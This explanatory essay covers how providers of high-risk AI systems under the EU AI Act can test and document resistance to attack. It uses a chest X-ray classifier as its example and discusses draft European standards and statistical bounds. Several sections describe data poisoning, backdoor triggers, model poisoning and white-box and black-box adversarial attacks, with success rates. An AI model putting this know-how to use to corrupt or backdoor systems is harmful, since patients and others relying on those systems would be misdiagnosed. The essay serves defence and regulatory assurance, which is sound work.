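# Showing that high-risk AI systems resist data poisoning and adversarial inputs

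## What has to be shown, and what a test can show

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Anyone who can alter those examples, the ready-made parts the developer starts from, or the inputs to the finished system can change what the system does without touching its code. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Laws that make developers answer for such attacks are much newer. The EU AI Act imposes strict requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and resilient against attack. The duty falls on the provider, the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own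 name.

A provider must therefore show both that the system keeps its declared performance, meaning the accuracy levels and metrics stated in the instructions for use, and that it holds up when someone tries to corrupt it. An ordinary accuracy test is direct evidence of the declared performance, but much weaker evidence of resistance to attack than one might expect.

### A chest X-ray model, from data to updates

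One example is a model that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its provider collects labelled images from several hospitals, trains a neural network on them, sells it to other hospitals, and occasionally retrains it on newer images.

Hospital staff are the first people who could interfere. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar case, in which an insider has access to the archive that feeds a pneumonia detector. Radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators contribute images as part of their jobs. They could carry out data poisoning (manipulating training data to change how the trained system behaves) without access to the provider's code.

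Crude poisoning makes the whole model worse and, according to NIST, usually shows up in the standard performance figures. A backdoor is harder to see because its hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the usual laboratory design. The experimenters put a small white square in the corner of some training images, at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and relabelled all of those images as one chosen class. They then tested each model on two sets of images. An unmodified set gives the clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked data. A second set, with the square added, gives the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. A model that scores high on both is worrying because its clean accuracy doesn't reveal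 the backdoor.

A real attacker might need far fewer images than that. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 250 poisoned images in a training set of a million, or 0.025%, and conclude from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, with success rates typically of 60% or more. That range combines results from quite different kinds of model, and their hospital scenarios are projections, not documented incidents. The attacker also doesn't have to control the diagnosis attached to each image. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the images while someone else supplies the labels, though this typically takes more poisoned samples.

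The provider will probably start from a pre-trained network that somebody else has published or sold, and adapt it to X-rays. In model poisoning, an attacker manipulates such a component before it goes into the system. NIST uses the term more widely, for any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. That includes attacks on joint training schemes where each hospital sends updates to a central server. Model poisoning can also create a backdoor, and NIST describes some backdoors designed to survive when a developer retrains the last few layers of the network on clean data. A backdoor is thus an effect that either data poisoning or model poisoning can produce.

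Once the model is in use, an attacker can alter the X-rays themselves. An adversarial input is one designed to make a trained system err. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on AI cybersecurity from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, defines an "adversarial example" more narrowly, as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Most laboratory work uses inputs of this kind, with pixel changes too faint for a radiologist to notice. Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation, so a test limited to faint perturbations would have missed these inputs.

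Each retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the data. Attackers poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal after release, and NIST points out that in each case they relied on the model being updated with new data. An X-ray model that retrains on images from customers is exposed in the same way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard on statistical testing, requires anyone whose network keeps learning in use to assess the updated network on both the old and the new data distributions.

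Many failures involve no attacker. A hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the images look slightly different, and the model's accuracy drops. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, use this as an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives. They read the Act as covering accidental errors and faults under "robustness" and deliberate interference under "cybersecurity". In a hospital, the two may look the same. In the scenario with the 250 images, the model misses cancers in particular demographic groups, and nobody reports a problem because the errors resemble health disparities that doctors already know about.

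A provider can collect a few hundred images from a new scanner and measure how well the model performs on them, but no one can collect a representative sample of what an attacker will do, because the attacker may choose the input after studying the system.

### The threat model

Any claim that a system resists attack needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and knows, what they can change, and what resources they have. The hospital insider described by Abtahi and colleagues might want the model to fail for one group of patients. The insider knows roughly what type of network the provider uses and can slip images into the collection over weeks or months, but cannot reach the code, the training machines or the deployed system. If any of these details changes, a different test is needed.

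Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can typically only submit queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, but white-box tests are still worth running because they show how a system performs in the worst case.

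The gap between the two can be large. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) reports tests of a malaria-screening model, compressed to run on small devices, using a dataset of 27,558 images. The model's clean accuracy was 97.90%, but it fell to 0.00% under a white-box attack that adjusted each image step by step. Accuracy was 81.00% under a black-box attack that built the altered images on a substitute model and transferred them to the target. The last two figures are both robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on test data that a stated attack has altered within a stated limit, and neither means much without its threat model. The 81% holds only for that one transfer attack. Other black-box methods refine an image by querying the target, and NIST reports that recent ones typically succeed with fewer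 than 1,000 queries.

### Four kinds of evidence

A provider can present results on a random sample, results of a deliberate search for failures, a mathematical proof, or records of how it built the system.

In random sampling, the familiar method, the tester draws X-rays from the population that the model will serve and counts the errors. ISO/IEC asks the tester to set the pass mark beforehand and justify it, so that no one can choose one to suit the result. Sampling measures common errors well but rare ones badly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that considers one at-fault accident worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive its cars for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that they are good enough.

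A deliberate search concentrates its trials where failure looks likely. Uesato and colleagues tried this on AI agents trained to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. Such agents fail often early in training, so the researchers used those failures to train a second network to predict which starting situations are dangerous. They then tested the finished agent in the situations predicted to be most dangerous. In the median case, random testing needed about 110,000 runs to find one fall by the humanoid, while the search needed 33. For the car, the figures were about 1,000 and 5. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions, so it could miss an entirely new weakness.

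They also showed how to estimate the natural failure rate from such a lopsided test. Each failure in a situation x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is how often the situation arises naturally and q is how often the tester picks it. Averaging the weighted failures over all runs gives an unbiased estimate. This is still a rate for accidents, because an attacker does not pick situations at their natural frequency.

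One failure proves that a system has a weakness. If a search finds no failures, either the system is strong or the search was weak. NIST describes a series of published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and a single team circumvented 13 of them. These failures explain the insistence on adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the defence.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit changes an output, so it does not depend on the skill of whoever searches for attacks. For a given X-ray, it could guarantee that no alteration below a certain size turns "pneumonia" into "no pneumonia". It guarantees nothing about attacks outside the limit, which probably include cropping the image. NIST notes that formal verification scales poorly to large networks, and that randomized smoothing, which does work at scale, typically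 certifies only some of the test images. Machine learning does not yet have proofs comparable to those behind some modern cryptography.

Records are evidence about the provider's work: where each batch of images came from, who could edit it, which supplier delivered the pre-trained network, and what tests the provider ran, with what thresholds. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a separate chapter on documentation, which covers vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing. A provider that cannot reasonably use some technique may substitute another measure if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. The draft also states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". A complete file does not show that the model behaves well. But records can help with poisoning that tests miss, since a tester who does not know what the trigger looks like cannot put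 it on the test images. NIST considers poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases notoriously hard to defend against, and recommends access controls on the training data and verifiable records of its origin.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose a tester runs 300 X-rays through the model and it gets every one right. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit for it.

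If the model fails on a fraction p of all cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is 1% (0.99% without the approximation), and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. The carmaker would need about 300 million faultless miles.

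Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and quotes the statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper was titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that in drug safety the rule also applies within subgroups. For the X-ray model, if only 30 of the 300 images show children, the bound for children rises to about 10%.

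The bound is most useful for a specific, serious kind of failure, such as classifying an obvious pneumonia as healthy. A classifier with 97.9% accuracy would make about six errors of some sort in 300 images, and a single failure raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The trials must also be independent, so 300 images of forty patients do not count as 300 trials. The bound holds only for the population that the tester sampled, so the tester has to restart the count for a new scanner.

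This calculation doesn't account for an attacker, who can search for errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this on an artificial task where they knew the right answer for every point. A network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They tested it on 20 million random points and saw no errors, which by the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1 in 7 million. They then found errors by starting from a correctly classified point and searching step by step along the surface of its sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they could find was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

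Geometry explains how errors can be rare yet close to most inputs. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so a patch of errors covering even a small share of the surface is close to nearly every other point. For a model with error rate μ on a sphere in D dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues show that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√D, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the figure that 300 trials without an error support, that limit is about 0.10. For the limit to double, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000. These numbers do not carry over to a hospital, because X-rays do not lie on spheres and the same search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions. But random sampling can still miss nearby errors there. The malaria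 model sorted nearly 98% of ordinary images correctly and none of those altered by the white-box attack.

Three hundred ordinary X-rays contain no backdoor trigger. A sound model and a backdoored one that misreads every image with the trigger could therefore both pass all 300, and both would get the same bound of 1%.

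## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets general duties. The Act does not set a minimum number of X-rays to test or a maximum error rate. Other provisions require the provider to choose its own figures, test against them and keep the results. European standards will eventually supply much of the technical detail, but in late 2026 most of them are still drafts.

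### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the official wording, which has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Under Article 8, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A level of accuracy that suits a tool for sorting a radiologist's queue might be far too low for one that sends patients home, and a level that is acceptable in 2027 may be inadequate by 2030.

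Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. The paragraph names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which is probably the hardest of the three to measure in a standard way.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's performance. The choice of metric matters. If one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, a model that always answers "no pneumonia" is 90% accurate even though it misses every case. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could change them. For the X-ray model, a new type of scanner would be one such circumstance.

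Paragraph 4 covers accidents. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. For example, a hospital technician might upload an image upside down, or an archive might strip the patient's age from the file. The provider must take technical and organisational measures. One option is redundancy, which can include a backup or fail-safe plan. For instance, the X-ray system could pass an image to a radiologist without a suggested diagnosis whenever the image looks unlike anything in the training data. A second copy of the same network would be a poor backup because it would make the same mistakes.

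The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. If the X-ray model's own diagnoses become the labels for its next round of training, a bias in one version can grow stronger in the next. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, model flaws and confidentiality attacks, which extract private information about the training data or the model.

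Those five verbs call for different kinds of evidence, and a single figure for robust accuracy would cover very little of it. Suppose someone slips poisoned images into the X-ray archive. To prevent this, the provider might restrict who can add images, with access records as evidence. To detect it, the provider might screen new images, and a tester can measure the screening by planting poisoned images and counting how many it catches and how many clean ones it flags by mistake. To respond, the provider might halt retraining and warn hospitals, and staff can rehearse both steps. To resolve the attack, the provider might remove the images and retrain the model. For control, the provider might have a radiologist read every X-ray, so that a backdoor that gets through does less harm.

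The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not clearly cover the hospital insider in the earlier example, who is authorised to upload images but not to tamper with them. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard instead refers to "malicious third parties" in its definition of cybersecurity, citing recital 76 of the Act. That fits the insider better, although it is still odd to call a customer's employee a third party. Excluding insiders would defeat much of the purpose of listing data poisoning, so a careful provider would include them in its threat model.

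### From duties to test reports

Article 9, on risk management, contains the Act's central rule on testing. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, and during development as appropriate. They must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

For ordinary errors, a probabilistic threshold has a clear meaning. The X-ray provider might commit to showing, with 95% confidence, that the model misses at most 1% of obvious pneumonias among the patients it will serve. By the rule of three, 300 independent cases without a miss would be enough. For attacks, the meaning is less obvious because the attacker chooses the input. The provider can still set a threshold for a stated attack, such as a robust accuracy of at least 80% on 1,000 randomly chosen images when the attacker may change each pixel by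 up to a given amount. But Article 9 does not require the provider to choose a strong attack.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also record where the training data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, which pre-trained third-party components it used, and what cybersecurity measures it took. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Dates and signatures make it harder to alter the record later, though they don't make a weak test stronger. After an incident, an investigator can use the file to check whether the provider set the test's threshold before it had the result.

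Before anyone can write a test report against a legal phrase, someone has to break the phrase into things a person can check. Buscemi and co-authors have done this for the Act's requirements on high-risk systems, mapping each one to verification activities. Doing the same for Article 15 and the X-ray model might produce the following list.

| Requirement | What the provider could check | Evidence |
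|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy | Errors on random samples from each hospital and scanner | Test report against a threshold set beforehand |
| Consistent performance | The same tests on every new version and on recent images | A series of comparable reports |
| Resilience to faults | Damaged files, missing data, a new scanner, the handover to a radiologist | Test report and incident log |
| No harmful feedback loop | Whether the model's own diagnoses enter its training labels | Data records |
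| Data poisoning | Who could add or edit images, and whether screening finds planted ones | Access records and detection rates |
| Model poisoning | Origin of the pre-trained network, and a search for backdoors | Supplier records and search results |
| Adversarial inputs | Accuracy under stated attacks, including adaptive ones | Robust accuracy together with the threat model |

The two poisoning rows rely heavily on records because tests on clean images can miss a backdoor.

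Article 43 determines who assesses whether a system meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive applications, the provider does this itself. A company that sells a hiring system, for example, checks its own quality management and documentation and declares that the system conforms. No outsider has to see the test results before the first sale, though authorities can demand the documentation later. Products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I follow the assessment procedure for that type of product. For an X-ray model sold as a medical device, this will normally involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

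The rules differ for biometric systems, whose providers may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. A notified body must do the assessment if neither exists or if the provider has followed a standard only in part. The lack of finished standards therefore takes away the option of self-assessment.

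Some systems will need a new assessment after a substantial change. National regulatory sandboxes will let providers test their systems under an authority's supervision before release.

### When the duties apply

The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into Annex I products. Annex III uses include biometrics, employment, education and migration, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI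 Act* (2025), still listed both dates when the Parliament's research service updated it on 21 October 2026.

One reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

The postponement gives providers more time to prepare, and it could also leave more systems outside the high-risk rules. Under Article 111, those rules generally apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An X-ray model released in early 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years if its provider doesn't significantly change the design.

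### The draft standard on attacks

CEN and CENELEC write the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, at the European Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that complies with the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as moving the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the system does not conform.

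The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* ("EN" marks a European standard and "pr" a draft). It covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional IT security to other standards. If an intruder steals a password for the hospital's image archive and uploads poisoned images, prEN 18282 covers the poisoned images but not the theft. A provider will need to deal with both, because the training data isn't protected if the archive's access control fails.

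Under the draft, the provider first determines the circumstances in which the individual system operates, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the relevant risks. These results feed into the system's overall risk management. The provider selects measures, tests them and documents everything only after this analysis.

The chapter on measures closely follows the wording of Article 15(5). It has one section each on data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Each section has a heading for each of the five verbs, for 25 in all. A single section at the end covers threats related to generative models, including large language models.

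The definitions set how far each of these duties reaches, and some are broader than the Act's own wording. Article 15 describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set. The CEN-CENELEC draft also includes data that a system uses or retrieves while it is running, such as a document it looks up to answer a question. Model poisoning covers tampering with a model's parameters, architecture or training process, as well as with pre-trained components. The draft limits adversarial examples to small perturbations, so that definition alone would leave out the altered phishing pages. But it separately defines model evasion as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change. A provider that tests only faint changes to pixels would therefore have trouble arguing that it has covered the whole section.

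The testing chapter has nine parts:

- general requirements
- life cycle triggers, which concern when to test
- types of cybersecurity testing
- poisoning resistance testing
- adversarial testing
- confidentiality testing
- model or algorithm exploitation testing
- composite and red-team testing, in which testers combine methods or play the attacker
- acceptance criteria

The part on adversarial testing has the most detailed structure. It separates choosing relevant attacks from designing and running the test, and puts assumptions about the attacker's knowledge under their own heading. That heading is justified because the malaria-screening model's results depended heavily on what the attacker knew.

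The chapter probably does not set detailed numerical limits for each kind of system, because all nine parts fit into about three pages in CEN-CENELEC's page numbering, and the acceptance criteria share a page with the start of the next chapter. The draft's stated scope does include "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. A criterion can be objective without setting one number for all systems, for example by requiring the provider to set a threshold in advance and meet it. But the weaker the criterion, the more the outcome depends on the provider's own choices.

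### What has become of the drafts

Work on prEN 18282 began on 5 November 2024, according to the project record kept by CEN-CENELEC's German member. On 7 May 2026 the draft went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July. The draft's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but the European Parliament still counted the standard as under development on 21 October.

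CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track for AI standards that the standards bodies adopted in October 2025. If an enquiry vote is positive, they can skip the formal vote that normally follows and leave the comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, any gap that experts found in the acceptance criteria this summer will remain in the published standard.

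A vote against would cause a delay, though perhaps not a long one. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry at the end of January 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that too few countries voted in favour, that they represented too small a share of the population, and that the draft drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and it was published as a standard by July. On 19 October, less than nine months after the failed enquiry, the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

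That makes EN 18286 the first and so far only harmonised standard under the Act. It covers how a provider's organisation works, so complying with it creates no presumption that an X-ray model is accurate or hard to attack. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, would support Article 9, including its testing rule. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the draft was open for comment until the end of July 2026.

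The standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind. In February 2026, ETUC reported that a joint draft on the two subjects, prEN 18229-2, was about to go to the Commission before its enquiry. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on transparency and included no general standard on accuracy or robustness. The two subjects then reappeared as separate projects, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, has one entry for accuracy, prEN 18229-4 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), and another for robustness, prEN 18229-5. The Commission had also treated them as two areas in its original request.

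The cybersecurity draft took 18 months to go from project start to enquiry. At that pace, the two new drafts would reach enquiry in February 2028, two months after the duties begin for hiring and biometric systems. They will probably move faster, because the committee can reuse the text of the joint draft. But a provider that has to settle its test plan during 2027 can't count on a finished standard for Article 15(1) or 15(4).

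Outsiders have trouble following this work. ETUC notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality rules, and anyone who wants to read prEN 18282 in full has to buy it, which costs at least €149.80 in Germany. On 25 November, the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed an inquiry into the Commission's part in the process without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she still called for more openness.

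### Undefined words and missing thresholds

Nolte and colleagues have three main complaints about the wording of Article 15.

The Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform "consistently" but does not define the word. An X-ray model might average 97% accuracy over a year while scoring 99% in one hospital and 90% in another. A new version might match the old one's overall accuracy but fail on different patients. Each model is consistent in one sense but not in another, so a provider could choose the sense that suits its results. It is also unclear how large a drop in accuracy would breach the requirement.

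They also point out that a system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but simply "resilient" to attacks. The second requirement could be stricter, since it makes no allowance for what is possible. It could equally be more lenient, because "as possible" obliges a provider to keep improving for as long as it can, while "resilient" might only require a sufficient level. The rest of paragraph 5 favours the lenient reading, since it refers to circumstances, risks and what is appropriate. That reading would help providers, because no known method makes a large neural network immune to every attack. But it would also mean that the Act demands more effort against faults than against attacks, which legislators can hardly have intended.

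The third complaint is that the Act regulates AI systems, while most research tests models. A model is one component of a system, alongside data processing, interfaces and the people who use it. The malaria model's robust accuracy of zero, for example, describes only the model. In a clinic where images travel directly from the microscope to the software over a secure connection, and a technician checks every slide, an attacker might never get the chance to alter an image. Conversely, a model that scores well in the laboratory may sit behind software that resizes images in a way an attacker can exploit. A provider therefore can't copy a robustness figure from a research paper into its file without showing that it holds for the whole system. The provider should still test the model even if the surrounding system is protected, because safeguards such as secure connections do little against an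 insider.

There are still reasonable arguments for leaving the numbers open. CEN-CENELEC argues that the effect of a security measure depends on the model, the data, the scale of the system and the environment, and that techniques are more mature for some types of AI than for others. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for X-rays but not for job applications. If every provider had to show a failure rate below 0.1%, each would need 3,000 independent cases without a failure, and the provider of a tool for a rare disease might need years to collect them. Also, if the law set a threshold for one attack, providers would harden their models against that attack, and real attackers would use a different one.

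These are good arguments against setting a single number in the Act, but weaker ones for leaving so much to the provider. The company with the hiring system chooses the attacks, the metric and the threshold. It may use substitute measures, which the draft standard allows, and then it assesses itself. Even if it makes every choice honestly, the resulting test may be very easy to pass.

A standard could specify what a claim must contain while leaving the numbers to context. It could require every provider to state the threat model, test the whole system as well as the model, use at least one adaptive attack, and explain why the threshold is high enough for the people affected. It could also define "consistently", for instance as a maximum drop in accuracy between versions and between hospitals, with the provider declaring the size of the drop. These rules could fit under the headings on attacker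 knowledge and acceptance criteria in prEN 18282. A notified body could then reject the X-ray provider's file because its threat model left out hospital staff, even though no law specifies how many X-rays are enough.

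## A diagnostic imaging system: keeping declared accuracy true after updates

Suppose the provider of the chest X-ray model tests it on 10,000 images, finds that it classifies 9,000 correctly, and declares 90% accuracy. Whether a hospital can rely on that figure depends on how the provider chose the images and on what happens to the model after the test.

### Supporting the declared figure

The provider first has to decide what to measure. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as letting the provider choose the accuracy metric, but calling for separate figures for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. Two obvious metrics for the X-ray model are sensitivity, the share of pneumonias it finds, and specificity, the share of patients without pneumonia it clears. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a random pneumonia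 image a higher score than a random image without pneumonia, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the cut-off between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", but a hospital also needs to know the sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off it uses.

The test images must also be new to the model. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends in guidance from December 2024 that test data generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. If a provider tries ten versions of a model on the same 10,000 X-rays and releases the best, it has in effect tuned the model to those images, and the declared accuracy will probably be too high. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they guard against this. It also asks how manufacturers established the correct diagnosis for each image, and whether the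 model's errors tend to coincide with errors in those diagnoses. If the same radiologist supplies the diagnoses for training and testing, the model will seem more accurate than it is, because repeating that radiologist's mistakes will count as correct.

With 9,000 correct answers out of 10,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%, so the provider could safely promise 89% but not 90%. The interval is wider for small subgroups. For 200 children, a measured accuracy of 90% has an interval of about 86% to 94%. Breakdowns by hospital, scanner or patient group are still useful, because a pooled figure can be badly misleading.

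### What happened at a new hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a network on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital, with no patient in both the training and test sets. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions and 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

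Different rates of pneumonia at the hospitals explain much of this result. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the pooled test. Networks can easily learn to do this. Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise the hospital from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both NIH and Mount Sinai. They then built training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at the two hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. Training on the unequal sets raised the score on pooled test images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

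The pooled model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its score at either of its source hospitals. The 0.931 figure had been inflated from the start, and separate results for each hospital would have shown this before release.

Some of the losses were probably real, though. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, a drop consistent with distribution shift. Differences in labelling may have contributed, since different language-processing software extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports.

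The Indiana result also has a wide confidence interval, from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. If a model found 37 of those 39, its measured sensitivity would be 95%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. So a provider needs to plan its test set around the number of pneumonia cases in each group as well as the total number of X-rays.

### Accuracy after release

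A model's performance can differ even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, from February 2020 to February 2021, but 0.67 on the second, which extended to January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time alone may not explain the difference.

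Updates to the imaging equipment are another cause. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, a multi-centre study of breast ultrasound, found that some diagnostic models performed well on images from the updated software while others generalised poorly. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and co-authors in which performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. Those combinations came from several fields, so the figure does not predict how often X-ray models will degrade.

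Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff receive an alert when a new scanner model appears or an imaging setting falls outside the range seen before. They also plot weekly counts on control charts, with upper and lower limits based on earlier data, and investigate any count outside those limits.

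The weekly count fell to zero for two of the algorithms. In one case, someone had changed the text description attached to a type of scan, so those scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change to the clinic's technical architecture had the same effect. An accuracy test on stored images would have missed both failures because the models still worked.

Run counts and scanner alerts do not measure accuracy, which requires someone to establish the right answer for recent patients. Cook and colleagues can do this for three algorithms that draw outlines on scans, because specialists correct the outlines by hand and the team can compare the corrected versions with the originals. Most radiology AI has no such routine corrections to compare against. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, and dependent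 on confirmed diagnoses.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the images that the AI called normal. The sample has to be quite large, though. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia and that the model calls about 900 images normal. If radiologists check 300 of those images and find no missed pneumonia, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the miss rate. That would be 9 misses per 900 images, or 9% of all the pneumonias, so the model's sensitivity could be only about 91%.

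### An update that is better on average

Suppose the provider retrains the model on newer images and tests both versions on the same 10,000 cases. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 |

The update fixes 500 errors and introduces 300 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips, here 300 of 10,000, or 3%.

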